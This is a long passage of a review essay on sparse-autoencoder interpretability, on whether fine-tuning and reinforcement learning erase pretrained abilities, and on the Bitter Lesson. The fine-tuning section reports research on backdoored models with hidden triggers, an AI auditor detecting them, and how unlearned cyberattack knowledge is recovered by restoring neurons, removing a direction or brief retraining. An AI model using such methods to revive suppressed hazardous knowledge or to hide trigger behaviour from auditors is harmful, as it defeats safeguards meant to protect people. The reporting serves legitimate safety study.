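The loss adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error. The penalty shrinks the coefficients just as it shrinks neurons' activations. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest coefficients. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU sets a coefficient to zero if it falls below its entry's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

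The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers, so different combinations can reproduce x equally well. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first plus four times the second gives x exactly, and so does five times the third. The SAE's sparsity term favors using the third, because that takes one active entry instead of two and gives an L1 penalty of 5 instead of 7. The network itself may or may not treat (0.6, 0.8) as a single concept.

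Theory offers reasons to hope that the sparse description is the right one. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that networks trained to classify represent the underlying features of their data linearly, and that sparse coding can recover those features if only a few are present at a time. They also cite an older test in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. People were right 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary word vectors and 71% when they came from sparse versions of those vectors.

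The argument depends on assumptions about the data, and finding the sparsest description is computationally hard in general. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple autoencoder partly because a more powerful method might recover features that the network itself can't access.

### The case for dictionaries

The original evidence comes from the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied. On the rubric that gave the median neuron a score of 0, the median dictionary entry scored 12, and the rater didn't know which were which. Scores from a single rater on the research team are weak evidence on their own, but the entries also did better on an automated test. Given a description of a neuron or entry, a language model had to predict which word fragments that neuron or entry makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

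For example, their entry for Arabic script fires mostly on that script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the fragments on which the entry fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron responds so specifically to Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers switched the entry off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic. When they forced an entry to a high value, the model generated text that matched their interpretation of that entry.

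These effects are the best argument that the dictionary reveals something about the network. The SAE learns only from the layer's activations, not from how the rest of the network uses them, so its objective can't have produced the match between when an entry fires and the effect it has. But the researchers chose the Arabic entry because it was easy to test. For the dictionary as a whole, replacing the layer's activations with their reconstructions raised the loss 21% as much as zeroing them did. A dictionary with 131,072 entries reduced this to 5.5%.

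Later work supports the comparison with neurons. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that Fereidouni and colleagues found SAE features to be more monosemantic than individual neurons. However, circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, so sparsity alone is no longer a reason to prefer a dictionary.

Steering is a more practical causal test. A researcher fixes an entry's coefficient at a high value while the model generates text, and checks whether the text turns to the entry's supposed topic. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple alternatives steered better than SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that this result underrated SAEs. They labelled entries using posts from the Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to entries that fire often on posts with that tag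 and rarely on others. They then kept the best matches among the entries that seemed likely to affect the model's output.

With these labels, SAEs steered the model almost as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but less well than prompting. To score well, an output had to be fluent, follow the instruction and include the topic. But Jørgensen and Hansen picked promising entries and tuned the steering strength for each one, whereas the original benchmark used a single strength for all. Their result shows that some entries in a dictionary steer well, but it doesn't establish that a typical entry does.

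The edit's effect also provides little evidence about the rest of the dictionary. The method adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the edit only adds a multiple of one direction to the activations. The model can respond to that direction even if the SAE describes everything else badly.

### Feature absorption

The objective sometimes favours a dictionary that is wrong in a predictable way. Suppose 20% of inputs mention a dog, another 30% mention a different animal, and the network has one direction for "animal" and another for "dog". A dictionary with an entry for each direction would use the animal entry on 50% of inputs and the dog entry on 20%, for an average of 0.7 active entries per input.

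The SAE can use fewer active entries by making the dog entry's direction the sum of both directions. The animal entry can then stay off when there is a dog, so it fires on 30% of inputs, and the average number of active entries falls to 0.5 with equally good reconstruction. This arrangement also lowers an L1 penalty, though by less. If the two directions are perpendicular and both concepts have a strength of 1, the combined entry needs a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, where the separate entries needed 2 in total. The average penalty falls from 0.7 to about 0.58.

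This is called feature absorption. The animal entry means "animal, except dogs" and misses 40% of the inputs that mention animals. Its strongest examples would still all be animals, so a researcher would probably label it "animal" and trust it too much. The dog entry's direction includes the animal direction, so the information is kept, but the entries no longer correspond one to one with the network's concepts.

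*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured the effect using entries for a word's first letter, where the right answer is always known. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates of absorption. The link with width makes sense because a wider dictionary has more room for specific entries like the one for dogs. Greater sparsity also went with more feature splitting, in which several entries share what one entry represents in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had seen an extreme case of splitting in one dictionary, where over a hundred entries responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

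One attempted solution, the Matryoshka SAE, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest. If the animal entry is in the first part and the dog entry isn't, leaving the animal entry off for dogs raises that part's reconstruction error. This fixes the example by adding another constraint, and it relies on the general entries ending up in the first part.

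### The wrong number of active entries

Researchers usually treat L0, the average number of active entries, as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that any other value gives the wrong dictionary.

One experiment used artificial activations built from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 present in each activation. A sparse autoencoder with an L0 (average number of active entries) of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some concepts together but still learned many correct entries. With an L0 of 5, every entry was a mixture. These mixtures had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, also limited to 5 active entries, had an error of 4.88, so training at this L0 favours the wrong dictionary.

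An SAE with too few active entries mixes concepts because it has to leave some out. If two concepts often occur together, an entry that combines them captures part of both, while an entry for only one misses the other completely. Concepts that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a negative sign, so an entry for French poetry might include a small negative component for Harry Potter. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, lowering the limit to 1.8 was enough to cause mixing, even though the SAE started at the correct solution.

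Starting training with L0 too low can do lasting damage, even if it is corrected later. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11 during training, the SAE still found the correct concepts. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many entries stayed wrong. The constraint continued to block a better solution after it was lifted, although that solution would have improved the description of the network rather than the network itself.

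This problem was milder in JumpReLU SAEs. They use a penalty instead of a fixed number of active latents, and a wide range of penalty strengths led to an L0 close to 11. Training found the number when it wasn't fixed in advance, as the argument against over-specification would predict.

For real models, nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from how much the dictionary's directions overlap, and from how well a few entries detect known concepts in more than 100 tasks. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, both estimates were about 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The overlap measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding an exact optimum. There may be no single optimum, since an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some entries and too low for others.

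They suspect that this explains the disappointing results for steering, because an entry that mixes concepts pushes the model in directions that never occur in training. Jørgensen and Hansen found that both low-L0 and high-L0 SAEs could steer, which is some evidence against this explanation. They also describe the SAEs behind the original negative result as having a high L0, but that may only mean high compared with other public SAEs.

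Even the correct L0 doesn't guarantee the correct dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on a harder problem, with 3,200 concepts packed into 100 dimensions and an average of 20 present at once. Each design had the right dictionary size and L0. When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, although it reproduced about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, almost all of them the most common concepts.

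TopK did best, beating the more flexible designs even though its hard quota is over-specified. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because the quota leaves less room for alternative descriptions. TopK also had an advantage because the people who set its quota knew the answer.

### Entries that fire too often

An SAE's entries are supposed to fire rarely, but some fire on 10–50% of word fragments. These dense entries are hard to interpret, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the dense entries are artefacts of training the SAE.

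They took an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed from the activations the directions its dense entries use, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new one had almost no dense entries. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary entries didn't have this effect. Dense entries therefore come from something in the model's activations, not just from training the SAE.

Some of the dense features have recognisable functions. In early layers, several track how far the text is into a sentence or paragraph. That information is relevant at almost every position, so there is no reason for these features to be sparse. In a late layer, others make next words that start with a particular letter more likely. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next word, and removing the pair's direction made the predictions more confident. The effect was much smaller when the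 researchers also froze the scaling in the model's normalisation step, which suggests that the model uses this direction to control its confidence.

Another group of entry pairs seems to have no fixed meaning. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with such pairs moved the model's writing towards whichever topic the entry had marked in that text. An AI judge found the result unclear in 2–5% of cases when it compared the writing with examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. This challenges the assumption that each entry should have the same meaning in every text.

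The dense entries also show how an SAE can find real structure in a network and add some of its own. Many come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two entries for a quantity that can go up or down, even if the network represents that quantity along a single line. The division into two "features" then comes from the SAE.

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense entries and think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Penalizing all dense entries might remove such mixtures, but it would also make the SAE less likely to capture things that the model represents all the time.

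### Dictionaries of random networks

If an SAE reveals what a network learned, it should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three kinds of random counterpart. The first was the model before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, which turn each word fragment into a vector.

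They also included a control that should fail, in which they kept the trained weights but gave every word fragment a new random vector each time it appeared.

Each SAE had 32 active entries and a dictionary 64 times as large as the number of activation dimensions. A language model described 100 entries from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated the entry. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The results held when the researchers changed the dictionary size or trained some SAEs on ten times as much text.

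The descriptions of random networks can be accurate. A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find an easily described entry that fires on "small" or "papers". But the entry reflects the text and the architecture, since the network was never trained.

Entropy, which here measures how many different words activate an entry, did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. It rose in later layers of the trained networks, as it should if entries become more abstract, but was generally lower in the random networks and didn't rise in the same way. Only the trained networks had entries that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions well.

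This fits an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. The SAE then found many single-word entries, but the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. Automated scores separated the trained and random versions of that model, and Heap and colleagues likewise found a larger gap in their smaller models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score can't show that an SAE has learned something from a trained network, not that SAEs learn nothing from one.

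### Random dictionaries and better tests

Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random. A third, less strict version let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B at comparable sparsity. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Causal editing tests whether changing coefficients can alter one fact about a thing, such as a city's country, without altering others.

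| Measure and type of SAE | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of descriptions (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one entry (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

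The softer version comes closest to the trained SAE, but training can change it too much for it to represent a random one. A similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by about 37 degrees, so 36% of its squared length can come from training. That leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with truly fixed parts are a fairer test, and they were clearly worse at reconstruction and causal editing. Only the concept-detection test did not distinguish a fixed random dictionary from a learned one, because with tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

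Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs, and they propose that every new design should have to beat such baselines. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of the tests measure how selectively an SAE's entries can remove a concept, and they sometimes gave an SAE worse scores the longer it had trained. Chanin recommends abandoning both.

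The most reliable test was a newer form of concept detection that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Repeating it on the same SAE changed the scores so little that a difference of about 0.01 between two SAEs is meaningful. The older version with a single dictionary entry requires a difference of about 0.035, so it could easily miss a modest advantage for a trained dictionary. Chanin trained four similar SAE designs from three random starts each, and on many tests a different design scored best for each start. Some reported improvements in SAE design may therefore be noise.

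Another useful check is whether dictionaries trained from different random starts agree, because structure that belongs to the network should turn up again. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares that agreement with the agreement between random dictionaries. When computing power was limited, reconstruction could seem to have stopped improving while the dictionaries' similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. Bricken and colleagues had more encouraging results across two separately trained transformers, where their Arabic entry had a match with a correlation of 0.91. But the matches they reported in detail were for entries they had picked as easy to analyse, which may be the ones most likely to reappear.

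## Does fine-tuning replace what earlier training found?

Fine-tuning, unlike a sparse autoencoder, can damage the network itself. Companies first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, which is called pretraining, and then fine-tune it to answer questions, refuse some requests or reason through problems. If fine-tuning erased what pretraining had found, crowding out would affect nearly every model in use. Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning redirects existing structure instead, but it can still do real damage. It can also leave an ability in place while making it almost impossible to reach.

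### Copying an answer or earning a score

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on written examples that each pair a request with an answer. It raises the probability of that answer one word fragment at a time, using the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The loss therefore depends on the answer's wording, length and order of steps, as well as on whether the answer is right.

Suppose a training example works out 17 × 6 by adding 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42. A model that would have subtracted 3 × 6 from 20 × 6 would also have reached 102, but the loss pushes it away from that method from the first number onwards. The example specifies a method as well as the answer, although the task requires only the answer.

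In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, a program can do the scoring by checking the final number or running the code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Both ways of multiplying would get full marks, so training has much more freedom here, though a badly designed scoring rule can still reward something nobody wanted.

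The model has to produce a good answer before training can reward it. A common method samples several answers to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. If the model solves a problem 1 time in 10, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one success. At 1 time in 100, the chance is about 8%. If all eight fail, their scores are the same, so the model has nothing to learn from.

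Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of methods a model uses, even when it rewards every correct method equally. Suppose the model uses method A on 30% of attempts and method B on 10%, both always work, and everything else fails. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.4. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the push towards a method is its probability times the gap between its score and the average, which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. A gets three times the push only because the model already tries it more often. The model could then lose the ability to solve other problems where A doesn't work.

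### Wrappers over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they knew in advance. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count how often a chosen letter, usually *a* and less often *b* or *c*, appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count only *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a*'s and adding one.

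Whether the model took this shortcut depended on its earlier training. If b had been the chosen letter in only 1 of 1,000 counting examples, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. If b had been chosen often enough and the shortcut failed on some of the fine-tuning strings, the model learned to count b's properly.

In the shortcut case, the model's answers suggested that it could no longer count a's. But after a gentle fine-tuning run, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability and made the model worse at counting b's. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one quantity from a network's activations, could also still recover the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, meaning a small, localised change to the output of an otherwise intact ability.

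They chose which neurons to delete by searching for deletions that improved the old task. Such searches can mislead, as Drori's nonsense circuit shows, because it performed a task the model had never learned. This is much less likely when deleting 15 neurons than when choosing a whole circuit, and the probes support the same conclusion as the deletions.

Another test is reverse fine-tuning, which means training the model on the old task again and measuring how fast the ability returns. When b had been common in pretraining, the model was counting a's well again within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the shortcut case, it took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had started out counting b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's perfectly, and did so only at the higher of two learning rates. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 isn't large, so the evidence that the old ability survived is weakest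 in the shortcut case, where the ability had seemed most thoroughly lost.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also affected how much survived fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. The probes lost some accuracy at the higher rate if b had been rare in pretraining. The study defines fine-tuning as training at low rates, so its general claim that fine-tuning rarely alters abilities depends partly on that definition.

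The researchers then took models that write children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. Under the most effective of three procedures, 12% of stories still had a twist, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to bring twists back, the figure was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. That difference could easily be chance, because almost all the percentages in this test are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. The loss is better evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

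*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) reports a similar result in a language model with 7 billion parameters, tested on keeping track of which object is in which box. Versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic or conversations, but not on this task, did better than the original. They still mainly used the same circuit, which had become better at passing along the position of the right object.

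### Comparing neurons before and after

If fine-tuning mostly reuses existing parts, individual neurons should keep the same functions. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared which neurons were active in the original and fine-tuned models using edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. The distance was small in all three model families tested, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5. Corresponding regions of the two models also seemed to have similar functions. But a neuron can fire in the same places as before and still contribute something different, so edit distance alone can't establish that its function is unchanged.

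Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model, a method that assumes individual neurons can be interpreted. The fine-tuned models had deliberately trained quirks. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular cue triggers. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. A third group had picked up traits through subliminal learning, from training data with no obvious connection to the trait.

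A neuron's old meaning can therefore help reveal what fine-tuning has added. Shone and Dunlap tested this in a blind audit, described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 68 fine-tuned models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. It audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Correct verdicts on models with a hidden behaviour |
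|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main directions that fine-tuning had changed | 61% |
| All of the above, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One model talked about Israeli food only when the date was 2027. The audit's prompts never mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times, which would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had given the relevant neurons new and unrelated functions.

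One would also expect reuse because all 68 models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. These weights can change a model's behaviour a great deal but have limited capacity to form new mechanisms. A long fine-tuning run that updates every weight would be a harder test of whether neurons keep their functions.

Fine-tuning may weaken an ability without erasing it. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) traced most of the effect of safety training to about 5% of neurons. Patching in only those neurons' activations restored over 90% of the safety performance without affecting general ability. Many of the same neurons also matter for helpfulness, but helpfulness and safety require different levels of activation from them. Training for one could therefore worsen the other, which could explain why safety training sometimes makes a model less useful, an effect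 known as the alignment tax.

Reusing earlier representations can also keep a network from finding the solution it would have learned from scratch. In *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task*, Lin trained two copies of GPT-2, one pretrained and one starting from scratch, on a decision-making task from neuroscience. The pretrained copy relied heavily on its existing representations, especially in later layers, while the other developed mechanisms more specific to the task. Whether that's a loss depends on the task, since a solution built on general-purpose representations may well transfer better than a specialised one.

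### When fine-tuning distorts features

The best-known evidence of damage comes from image classifiers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Ananya Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a new final layer. On average across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was 2% more accurate on images like those in the fine-tuning data but 7% less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image.

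Their explanation starts with the new final layer, whose weights are random at first. Its early errors cause large and fairly arbitrary updates to the pretrained layers, which adjust to fit it. These updates mostly affect how the network represents images like the training ones. Its representations of other images change less, so they no longer match the final layer, which has been trained on the altered features.

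Training the final layer first, and then the whole network, avoids much of the problem. In the same tests, this was 1% more accurate than full fine-tuning on familiar kinds of image and 10% more accurate on unfamiliar ones. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) still found distorted features after either procedure, though less distortion after the two-step one, in networks with only two layers. It proposes fine-tuning at two different speeds instead.

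These results don't contradict the studies of wrappers and reuse, because the starting conditions differ. An image classifier with new categories needs a new output layer, which starts out random, and the rest of the network adapts to it. A language model normally keeps its trained output layer during fine-tuning, so the rest of the network has no random layer to adapt to.

### Worked examples and unfamiliar rules

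Supervised fine-tuning looks worse when judged by a model's behaviour than by its neurons. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) gave a model some supervised training, then either more of it or reinforcement learning. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other was a navigation task that used compass directions in training and instructions such as "left" and "right" in the test.

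Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules, and supervised training made it worse. In the text-only navigation task, accuracy under the new rule started at 80.8%. It rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised training.

The model that scored 1.3% probably kept its ability to find its way. After seeing thousands of answers in compass directions, it may keep giving them whatever the instructions say. Chu and colleagues also found that they needed supervised training, because reinforcement learning only worked once the format of the model's answers was stable.

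The contrast also depends on the training examples. According to *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), supervised training on answers written by a stronger model can match or beat reinforcement learning in some settings, particularly for fairly small models. The study tries to close the remaining gap by filtering the training data. If filtering does close it, some of the narrowing comes from what the examples contain, not from learning by example as such.

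DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went furthest in letting a model find its own method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no example solutions in that stage. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was in the right place. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the model's answers grew longer and it began to go back and check its own steps. This stage included no examples of such checking, though the pretraining data had contained plenty of worked mathematics.

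R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, since nothing in the reward required it to be readable. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek put back a few thousand readable worked examples before reinforcement learning and added a reward for keeping to one language. This imposed language constraint slightly lowered performance, but R1 still scored 79.8% on the same competition, higher than R1-Zero. R1 also had more stages of training, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the examples, but they evidently didn't stop reinforcement learning from finding good solutions.

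### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

R1-Zero's improvement could mean that it had learned to solve new problems, or that it had become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

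Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 10% of the time each. After reinforcement learning, the tuned model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| Tuned | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the tuned model does more than four times as well. With seven or more, the base model does better, because it eventually solves both problems while the tuned model never solves B. The tuned model is the better choice for someone who needs one answer. The base model's wider range is useful only to someone who can recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones.

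Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in several families of real models. The tuned models did better at small k, and the base models overtook them at large k. Their main conclusion is that all the reasoning paths of the tuned models were already present in the base models. On this view, which is a measurable form of the crowding-out claim, reinforcement learning concentrates probability on methods that pretraining had found and loses some others.

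At high values of k, though, lucky guesses can raise a model's score. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A base model that varies its answers more will benefit more from luck. Programming problems are a better test because a program that passes a good set of checks is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern on those problems.

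The main reply is that the tuned models hadn't trained for long enough, or on enough kinds of problem. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They took measures to keep its answers varied and periodically reset the reference model that limits how far training can drift. The trained model beat the starting model at large k on many tasks, including some that the starting model didn't solve in any attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some tasks where it was already strong, mostly in mathematics, pass@k at large k fell, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

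Both sides have found a real effect, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) describes a method meant to get the benefits of one without the other. It starts from the view that ordinary reinforcement learning often just shifts probability between existing answers. The method uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models.

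Reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem the model never solves, and the teacher's guidance supplies the missing successes. So the new reasoning patterns come at least partly from outside the model, as they do in supervised training on a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues found that such supervised training could also extend a model's range. Here, a more tightly specified kind of training reaches solutions that the freer kind wouldn't have. ProRL is better evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range by itself, though its starting model had already trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1.

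It is less clear what should count as a new ability. A model that learns to carry out ten familiar steps in a row without error may solve problems it never solved before. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it completes them about 60% of the time. Pass@k can detect that change, but it can't be used to decide whether to call the result a new ability or a more reliable old one.

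### Suppressed, overwritten or less likely

When an ability disappears from a model's answers, there are three possible explanations, which call for different tests. The ability may have become less likely to appear, so that it still turns up if someone samples enough answers. It may be suppressed, meaning that the network still has the machinery or knowledge but something blocks its use. Or later training may have overwritten it.

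| State of the ability | Many sampled answers | Undoing a small internal change | Brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less likely | It appears occasionally | Often unnecessary | It returns quickly |
| Suppressed | It may never appear | It returns | It returns quickly, including parts the retraining didn't cover |
| Overwritten | It doesn't appear | It doesn't return | It returns no faster than in a model that never had it |

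Unlearning is the clearest case, because it is a kind of fine-tuning meant to make a model forget dangerous material while keeping its other abilities. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that had been trained to unlearn knowledge useful in cyberattacks. Some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, on a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had got right. Much of the knowledge was still there, but the usual test had measured only whether the model would pick the right letter.

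The methods that looked best on the usual test worked rather like a backdoor. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text, and their output disrupted how the model computed the answer. Other methods seemed to let the model work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end, and these did more damage to the model's performance on unrelated text.

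In some of the models, which have about 460,000 neurons each, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state was enough to rank suppressed answers first again, whereas restoring random neurons did almost nothing. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, 凤凰网 reports that removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Before that edit, these models would have failed the "most questions" standard, so if the figures cover the same questions, 14 of 23 undercounts the models that kept their knowledge.

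Brief retraining provides independent support. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. This design is better than retraining on the tested facts, which a model could learn again.

None of this measures whether the models could help someone carry out an attack. Some answers stayed lost even after the edits, so some knowledge may be gone, or the tests may have missed it. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a model may be unable to fully forget such knowledge once learned, because it is closely connected to other subjects. They suggest keeping dangerous information separate right from the start of training.

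A model can score poorly on a task it is able to do, even when nobody set out to suppress the ability. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* describes an MIT experiment from November 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Qwen kept repeating its reasoning and failed to finish its answers. Changing roughly 130,000 of its weights (0.016%) raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% without further training. Most of the gain came from fixing these faults, so the model must already have been able to do much of the mathematics.

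The same tests could help with the dispute over reinforcement learning. A tuned model that fails problem B in all 256 attempts may have lost the method for solving it, or may still use the method once in 10,000 attempts, which would give it only about a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256. Researchers could take the base model's correct solution to B and measure how much probability the tuned model gives it. They could also briefly retrain the tuned model on other problems that need the same method, alongside a control model that never learned it. If the tuned model started solving B much sooner than the control, reinforcement learning had made the method less likely without removing it.

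## When does a built-in assumption help, beyond sparsity?

Researchers build many assumptions into networks besides sparsity. They can design a network to treat a rotated molecule as the same molecule, or to divide work among specialized parts. These cases are useful to study because researchers sometimes know whether the assumption is true, but they rarely know this when they limit the number of active neurons or connections.

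### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. In 1997, massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. About 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In each case, Sutton sees built-in knowledge helping at first, then progress levelling off, and finally a breakthrough from scaling up search or learning.

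Part of his argument is that encoding knowledge takes researchers' time away from general methods. He also thinks built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it worse at using computation. He lists space, objects and symmetries among the things designers should leave for the system to discover.

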